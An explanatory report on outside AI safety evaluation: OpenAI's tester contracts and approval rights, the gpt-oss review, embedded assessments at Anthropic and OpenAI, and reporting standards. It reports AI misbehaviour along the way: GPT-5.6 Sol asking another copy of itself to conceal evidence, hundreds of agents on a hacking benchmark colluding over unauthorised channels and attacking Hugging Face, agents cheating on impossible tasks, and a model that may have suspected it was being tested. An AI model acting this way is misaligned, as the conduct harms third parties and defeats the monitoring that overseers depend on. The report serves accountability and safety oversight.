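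## OpenAI's agreements with its outside testers

An evaluator may need the developer's permission to report a score at several budgets or to release the run records behind it. The contracts that settle this are usually secret, but the appendix to OpenAI's 2025 blog post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* contains excerpts from the company's agreements with organisations that test its models before release.

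OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. They probably come from at least two agreements, because the tester is a "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" in another. Any one tester's contract may be stricter or looser than the excerpts.

### What the published terms mean for a rerun

The excerpted terms allow a tester to use its "work product", meaning what it creates or discovers for OpenAI, in research, teaching and academic papers, but not commercially. The tester must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. It must also protect OpenAI's confidential information, which includes nearly everything the tester sees or makes.

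| Term | Effect on someone who wants to rerun the evaluation |
|---|---|
| The tester's work product is confidential | The tester can't hand over run records without permission, so outsiders may be unable to recalculate the score |
| Outputs of unreleased models are confidential | The same applies to anything the model wrote during a test before release |
| Publication needs written approval | A tester who recalculates its own score by another rule needs approval for the new figure too |
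| Permitted uses must be non-commercial | A university could reuse its results in a paper, but a consultancy could not sell a reanalysis to an insurer |
| The agreement's own terms are confidential | Readers can't learn from the tester what it agreed not to do |
| Some duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets | Run records may become available, but probably too late to repeat the test |

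A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. The definition covers individual versions and snapshots. One excerpt exempts results from the generally available version. METR seems to have similar terms, since it writes that it can freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depended only on now-public information. But testers often work with early or helpful-only versions that OpenAI never releases. The records from these tests, which outsiders would most want to see, can stay confidential after the launch.

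The two-year limit appears only in the excerpt that mentions a "Researcher". Under that limit, a tester might be free in 2028 to share transcripts from 2026. Someone could then discover that a score had depended on a counting rule, but the release decision would be two years old, and OpenAI might well have withdrawn the model. OpenAI could also argue that transcripts containing a model's raw reasoning are trade secrets, a term the excerpt does not define.

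Information that the tester rightfully had beforehand is not confidential. A tester that brings its own tasks and harness can share them, and anyone can run them on the public model. The terms therefore restrict recalculating the original results more than repeating the tests.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but the publication clause requires approval without listing grounds for refusal or setting a deadline for an answer. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol post was about confidentiality and intellectual property. METR says OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

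### The work OpenAI orders

OpenAI commissions three kinds of work from outsiders. One is independent evaluation, in which the outside team uses its own methods to reach its own judgement about a capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included long unsupervised tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work, and hacking. OpenAI gave the testers early versions of the model and some of its own results. Biology and cybersecurity testers got versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought.

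In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI tests a model but do not run the tests themselves. OpenAI prefers this kind of review when a test needs equipment or skills that few organisations outside the big AI companies have.

In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and answer a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel to work through biological scenarios of their own with a helpful-only model. The panelists scored how useful the model's guidance would be to an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI said it wanted to learn how far the model could take a motivated novice towards competence. The scores are experts' opinions about novices, so checking them would require a new study with novices as participants.

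The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's own work. Robustness assessments test the same safety claims by different methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. OpenAI's methodology reviews are a form of confirmation, its independent evaluations fit under robustness, and its expert probing is mostly supplementation.

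The Frontier Model Forum also counts replication as confirmation, and OpenAI's list has no equivalent. In replication, an outsider runs the developer's own test again, ideally with identical prompts and scoring. The Forum considers this especially helpful when a result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and notes that it can uncover errors in the original test. It also acknowledges that replication is costly and requires a nearly identical version of the model, that models do not behave identically each time, and that a full replication might reveal company secrets. These difficulties are real, but the developer can reduce some of them.

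### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so OpenAI had to consider what gpt-oss-120b could do if a malicious actor removed its refusals and taught it dangerous skills. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this retraining itself, using capture-the-flag hacking challenges and tasks related to creating biological threats. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the "High" capability threshold in the company's safety policy.

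Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. According to METR (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a retrained version of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. They also had an hour to question the authors.

OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines had also included safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or what someone could do with them if they had more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then releases the new weights for others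 to use.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. Among other changes, OpenAI added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting built from procedures not available online, and reported refusals separately from other failures.

The model card also explains why OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

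- One was to use a best-of-several-attempts method in all evaluations. OpenAI had tried this in some places and expected little gain from rerunning the rest.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting published laboratory procedures, from the criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI thought that it provided a safety signal the other tests did not.
- The last was to measure how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse. OpenAI's earlier testing had found that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so it expected to learn little.

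This disclosure of methodological choices is useful because someone who doubts that extra attempts would make little difference knows what to test, and doesn't need OpenAI's permission because the weights are public. They would first have to retrain the model, though, which OpenAI says few outsiders are equipped to do on this scale. The card also doesn't explain why OpenAI declined eight recommendations. METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for not adopting some of its recommendations, but that doesn't help other readers.

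OpenAI says it incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference may come from a request for clear criteria for a "High" rating, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it reaches the rating through a "holistic process". It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

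The choice of criteria could matter, because on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model beat an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%). Readers can see both comparisons in the model card but can't tell which one counts. METR thought ProtocolQA might be decisive, because OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests. All the models scored below both the median expert (42%) and the expert consensus (54%) on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's verdict is still plausible, since gpt-oss scored below o3 on four of the five biology tests in the card, and o3 had come close to "High" without receiving that rating.

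METR's draft discussion of these criteria compared the published paper with an earlier version. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so, disclosed the deletion in a footnote, and reports that its conclusions did not change. Readers therefore know that METR saw relevant differences between the versions, but not what they were.

### How OpenAI pays its testers

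OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors with money, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. It says that payment never depends on an assessment's results, and that some assessors decline payment because of their organisation's philosophy.

METR, for example, accepts free use of models but no money. Barnes, who heads METR, says it puts independence and trustworthiness first because part of its role is to judge AI companies' arguments that their own models are safe. METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. This policy makes it harder to hire people who might otherwise work for those companies, because METR has to compete with the companies' salaries using money from other donors.

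OpenAI says it does not make payment depend on a test's results, and Apollo Research has a similar rule. Such rules remove the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but testers still depend on future contracts and access. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for its rule, because the published excerpts of its agreements contain no payment clause and a tester would need OpenAI's permission to publish its own.

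### Terms at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic has had similar powers over METR's work. The two organisations signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers when it had. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, although METR was free throughout to say that the review was taking place. METR wants to limit such powers to redaction in future.

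METR's review was critical, but Anthropic did not use its veto. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the most important question, the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%, which does little to show that a risk is very low. Five employees at first gave other answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

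The companies had less power over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. A company could also leave the project without public notice at any time before it approved the information to be included, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

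| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR says happened |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, 2025 | OpenAI could refuse approval | METR removed one passage and kept its conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, 2026 | OpenAI could refuse approval | METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto | Anthropic made no redactions |
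| Assessment of four companies' internal agents, 2026 | Each company could redact its own information or leave silently | Companies removed some supporting details, which METR marked only if it thought them highly relevant |

An earlier arrangement between Anthropic and METR was more open about redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted text of its own report and asked for a public opinion on the redactions, so readers had an outside opinion on text they could not see. METR considered whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. It judged the redactions justified and identified the ones that mattered to its assessment.

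Evaluators who work inside the companies have separate terms.

### The case for company review

Some of what testers learn is dangerous to publish. OpenAI gives them models that will answer harmful requests, and a biology or hacking evaluation may produce working instructions. OpenAI may recognise a hazard that the tester has missed, particularly one that depends on something only OpenAI knows about the model.

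Testers also see commercial secrets, such as raw chains of thought and details of training data. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's own six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

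The best argument for review is that it makes companies willing to share more. A company that can't control what a tester reveals has good reason to show the tester less, which makes the evaluation worse. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and learned of incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator that was free to publish anything but had access only to the commercial product would probably not have seen the reasoning or learned of the incidents.

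Review can also prevent mistakes, since an evaluator who has had a few days with an unfamiliar model may misread a setting that the developer would recognise at once. A false alarm could drive away a company's customers and would damage the evaluator's credibility. When METR sent the four companies a draft of its 2026 risk assessment a week before publication, their comments led to minor corrections.

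Companies have also approved serious criticism of themselves. OpenAI approved a post in which METR complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its thresholds, and Anthropic let METR publish the view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

However, these arguments justify less power than the published terms give OpenAI. A company needs the right to redact text to protect its secrets, and a chance to comment on a draft to correct errors. Neither purpose requires the right to withhold approval of a conclusion about risk because the company disagrees with it.

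### What a disclosure rule would expose

The objection to OpenAI's terms is that they would let it suppress a finding unnoticed, though none of these documents shows that it has done so. A company that approved only favourable reports could mislead the public even if every report were accurate, as drug companies have done by publishing only their successful trials. If OpenAI blocked a report, the tester might not even be free to describe the clause that allowed this.

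A tester may also hold back without being asked. METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested in its 2026 risk assessment. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is usually good practice, but a reader would want to know whether flattering claims had to meet the same standard. The companies had no right to approve that report, so removing approval rights would not remove this pressure.

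A sponsor can also influence an evaluation by choosing who does it. Evaluators use different methods, so a developer can choose one whose methods tend to produce low scores and never have to ask anyone to distort a result. OpenAI does not seem to have picked lenient reviewers for gpt-oss, given how many changes they requested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". Using a range of testers helps, since it is harder to find several accommodating testers than one, but OpenAI still chooses them all.

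The choice of question probably matters most. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says it engaged experts to "independently review and validate" its retraining method. That accurately describes the assignment, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for an endorsement of the decision to publish the weights, which METR did not assess.

A rule requiring sponsors to state their goals and choices would address this last problem fairly well. METR published OpenAI's conditions for the gpt-oss review, so readers can see what the review left out. The rule could also require sponsors to publish their approval terms and explain every recommendation they declined, including the eight that the gpt-oss card leaves unexplained. It would reveal less about the choice of tester, because a sponsor can easily name the organisations it hired, but outsiders would struggle to check why it passed over the others.

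Blocked reports would stay hidden unless the sponsor had to announce each evaluation when commissioning it, much as drug companies register trials. Even a complete list of evaluations would not show that a tester had deleted a passage at the sponsor's request, so testers also need a guaranteed right to tell readers about such deletions. No disclosure by the sponsor would reveal claims that the tester had decided not to make.

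## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Most outside evaluators test models over the internet from their own offices. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators work inside the company, which is called embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, defines it as access, usually on site, to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents that is comparable to what employees doing similar work have. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

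Some risks are hard to assess from outside the company. AI companies now use their own AI agents in research and engineering, and whether anyone would notice an agent misbehaving depends on monitoring software, permissions and staff routines that an outside tester never sees. An evaluator on site can examine these and ask the engineers about anything surprising. The company can also show the evaluator more sensitive material if the material stays on a company device in a company building.

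Companies take a bigger risk when evaluators work on site than when they test remotely, because evaluators may come across secrets they weren't looking for, or information that is embarrassing or legally awkward. GovAI's suggestions include supervising evaluators, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents. GovAI counts this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. METR (2026) calls it a collaboration with Anthropic but does not say which of them proposed it. It also does not mention payment, which METR's policy rules out.

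Anthropic had described many of these safeguards in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so the exercise also tested claims the company had made. METR says that Anthropic provided substantial access and made staff available, and mentions no refusals. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic later fixed, and METR concluded that none of them severely undermined the sabotage report's major claims.

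Rein wrote a 26-page report. Anthropic received it, some of METR's staff received a redacted version, and the public got a three-paragraph post. So in March, most of METR's staff and almost everyone else outside Anthropic could not have checked METR's conclusion. In May, METR published much fuller findings in its report on four companies' internal agents, including long quotations from Rein that give his reasons and doubts.

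### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to investigate. The terms and findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

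The two sides agreed on the scope on 29 July, and the visit began that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days. METR had just acknowledged that fully investigating such an incident could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, for a total of six days.

Six of the seven questions in the agreement resembled ones that METR had published the day before: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

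It was reasonable to ask whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour, and the investigators found that it had. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. METR's own list of questions also included how such behaviour arises in training, but the agreement excluded that, so the investigators could not examine how OpenAI had trained the model. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but the team could not pursue this.

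The agreement also excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how well OpenAI was investigating. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Its team received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. The team could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's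 infrastructure and had to ask for data.

The investigators therefore depended on how OpenAI selected the data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have had only the smaller selection. Until the third visit, they had also mistaken a recurring term in the messages for a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name.

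The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators could not read that many transcripts in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. They noticed that it often took the side of the agent it was reading about. They saw no specific case of it lying to them but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

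OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

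OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone. METR admits, as it did in its report on four companies' internal agents, that its relations with companies affected the redactions, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

### Another review with stricter terms

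In a separate review from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined how OpenAI monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

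OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The same two organisations were working at OpenAI under two sets of terms in the same weeks, and only the terms of the Hugging Face investigation allowed them to tell readers whether something important was missing. They expect more transparency in future.

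### Why outsiders can't rerun this work

Embedded evaluators see more than other testers, but very little of what they see is available outside the company. Only OpenAI has the transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation, so nobody else can check the investigators' count of the agents that joined the attack or dispute how they classified a message. Repeating the runs would require a model that OpenAI has deactivated.

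The reviews of monitoring systems are even harder to repeat because the company keeps changing the systems. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while the evaluators were testing it, and has since fixed the flaws they found. A second team with the same access would be testing a different system, so a different result would not show that the first team had made a mistake.

Outsiders can sometimes check facts against another source. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, and its account agrees with METR's about when Hugging Face shut the agents out. There is no such second source for an internal monitoring system. The nearest substitute for a rerun would be for the company to preserve the records and let another team analyse them on site, which would still require the company's permission.

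### Conclusions that rest on private facts

In a LessWrong post, Buck, who works at Redwood, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for giving the public a conclusion without the confidential facts behind it, and says he doesn't mean it as a criticism. If a report says that things look fine on the basis of facts it leaves out, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as their honesty. Stating a fact that readers can't verify isn't evidence-laundering, because they need only believe that the evaluator isn't lying.

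Buck puts Rein's work at Anthropic in this category, along with METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report. He thinks METR's report on four companies fits it only slightly, because it didn't attribute some information to a particular company. By his test, the Hugging Face report does fairly well because it gives counts, excerpts and a long account of its own weaknesses. METR's March post does badly because it said that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined Anthropic's claims but didn't describe any of them. A reader with a stricter idea of "severely" couldn't judge that statement until May.

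The practice gives the public an informed opinion on matters a company would otherwise keep to itself, but it also makes the evaluator's independence much more important. A commenter on Buck's post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about Enron's fraud because Enron was too valuable a client to lose. Buck agreed this was concerning but said Redwood could survive without official relationships with AI developers. METR relies on such relationships, so it is more exposed to pressure to keep quiet.

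Buck also asks what an evaluator should conclude when a company refuses access. An evaluator who makes a best guess rewards companies for hiding bad news. But if the evaluator assumes the worst, people who know the facts may stop taking the assessment seriously. For example, AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies, lost credibility with some Google DeepMind staff by marking Google down on security for disclosing little.

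GovAI's paper proposes terms that would deal with part of this. Evaluators would keep editorial control. The company would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and the company would have to give them its reasons for refusing any request for access.

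These terms would make it much harder for a company to turn a critical report into a mild one, and readers could see from a note on material redactions how much they were taking on trust. Readers still would not know whether another evaluator would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

### The September commitments and who pays

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that AI developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

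Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and pay for their work itself. Accenture also has a deal with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in business. NPR found that the two companies did not mention the potential conflict of interest in their press releases. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

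METR can afford to work without a fee. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and CNBC (2026) reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. METR lists foundations, individuals and AISI among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The credits it used at OpenAI were worth less than 1% of the new commitments, so it could probably have bought them, though not the transcripts.

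### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

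CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this, saying that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be accurate, because an employee who gives an evaluator information that the company considers sensitive may be helping the evaluation and breaking a rule at the same time. Either way, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be careful around evaluators. That hurts embedded work, because staff can point out problems that an evaluator would not have known to look for.

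### The terms OpenAI announced in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and the assessors have published some of their terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
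| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment; a public report |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

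Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but agreed that the programme did not fulfil the pledge.

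Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of a public report, but gives OpenAI some control over the information that a worried employee would volunteer. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

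According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on the grounds that sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. This is one of the more useful disclosures in these agreements because readers can see which questions the evaluators wanted to pursue but could not.

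The redaction terms come closer to what GovAI recommends. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions, which the reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring system could not do in October. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to remove any "non-public information", which could cover most of what an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report.

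Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids publishing results about such models. About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If the same term had applied to METR's investigation of the attack, METR could not have published most of what it found.

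## What reporting standards ask evaluators and sponsors to disclose

OpenAI agreed to different terms with each of its embedded assessors, so what readers learn about access, money and redactions depends on which assessor wrote the report. A common reporting standard could make these disclosures more consistent. In September 2026 NPR found that outside evaluators still had no uniform rules, though several groups had already drafted some. Academics, evaluators, governments and OpenAI have published voluntary recommendations since 2025, which differ most in what they say should be disclosed about the sponsor.

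### Six sets of recommendations

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting the context of an evaluation, either in a separate document or inside a system card. Evaluators would state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. They would also describe who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The template also has a place to list changes that would make the result obsolete, such as further training of the model.

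McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a narrower standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist covers the number of test items, the grading, the model version, the elicitation and the human scores used for comparison. It also covers the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, the findings that would disprove the report's conclusion, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. As an example of the problem it is meant to fix, *STREAM* describes how OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory troubleshooting, from multiple choice to open questions for its o3 model. The change may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't follow such changes unless the developer documents them.

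The AI Evaluator Forum's standard is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The Forum has twelve member organisations, and its chair, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 mostly covers the relationship between the evaluator and the developer.

Two documents come from governments. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, the Canadian AI Safety Institute sets out what any evaluator should report. *Best Practice*, a joint document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose contributing institutes are in nine countries and the European Union, covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out uplift studies, tests of safeguards and most tests of AI agents, which include many of the evaluations that matter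 most for safety.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on the harness, the budget and anything that could distort a score. In one of its examples, Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the control cases, so the score alone would have made the result look more reassuring than it was.

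The table compares the six. The AEF-1 column lists the parts of the standard that SecureBio, the biology evaluator, describes in an account of its own practice. SecureBio gives only key examples, so the column may be incomplete.

| | Audit Cards | STREAM | AEF-1 (SecureBio's examples) | Canadian guidance | International network | OpenAI playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's goal | Context of use only | No | Not among the examples | Why someone developed the evaluation | Why the evaluator is doing it | No |
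| Claim tested | Scope and type of evaluation | Capability, threat and deciding results | Which evaluations the evaluator ran | What it measures and which risk | The exact ability measured | Comparison, capability ceiling or safeguard test |
| Settings and budget | Set-up, computing and time | Model version, safeguards, elicitation | Model version, harness, tools | Model version, settings, prompts | Every setting, including discarded ones | Harness, tokens, attempts, time and cost |
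| Analysis choices | Reasons and assumptions | Scoring, uncertainty, other conditions tried | Enough detail to interpret the results | Scoring method and reasons for it | Scoring and averaging methods | Effect of refusals and cheating on the score |
| Run records | Not among its six features | One example question and answer | Not among the examples | No | Keep them, with no duty to publish | No |
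| Funding and conflicts | Selection and pay | No | Funding and other conflicts | Relationship with the developer | No | No |
| Limits on access or publication | Access and resources | Time to interpret results before release | Access, and whether redactions matter | No | Whether safeguards were on | No |

The international network has the strongest recommendations on settings that evaluators tried and dropped. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports only the best one is doing much the same as a drug company that picks a trial's main outcome after the trial. The network therefore recommends tuning prompts on most of the test questions and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. It also recommends that evaluators keep their full logs, because third parties can't verify the conclusions without them. But third parties can't use logs that stay private, and neither the network nor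 any of the five other standards clearly calls for publishing them.

In the earlier invented hacking test, a model broke in cleanly in 30 of 100 attempts, refused 18 and cheated in 12. Evaluators following OpenAI's playbook would report how many attempts the refusals had spoiled and how confirmed cheating had affected the score. A reader could probably work out most of the six possible scores from those figures. OpenAI cites METR's lowered time horizon for GPT-5.4 as a real case of such an adjustment.

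The playbook, however, has no line for the threshold, so a reader might not learn that it was 40%. STREAM has a line for the threshold but none for the number of cheating runs. A reader would need both to see that the verdict depended on how the cheating runs were counted. OpenAI's omission is a little awkward because METR had complained the year before that OpenAI would not disclose the thresholds it used for gpt-oss.

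### How SecureBio applies AEF-1

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and says it follows it in every assessment. It asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports state which version it used in each evaluation, how long it had access, and whether any shortage could have affected its judgement. SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with OpenAI's Astra, so readers know that a missing result might reflect a lack of time.

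SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses in every public report whether the company paid. It refuses any funding that depends on the results. It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and writing of its reports. A developer can review a report before publication and flag confidential business information, but cannot remove an unfavourable result. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

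These terms are much better than those in OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which require a tester to get the company's written approval before disclosing anything. An evaluator can't keep both promises if OpenAI refuses approval, so a reader would want to know which terms SecureBio signed.

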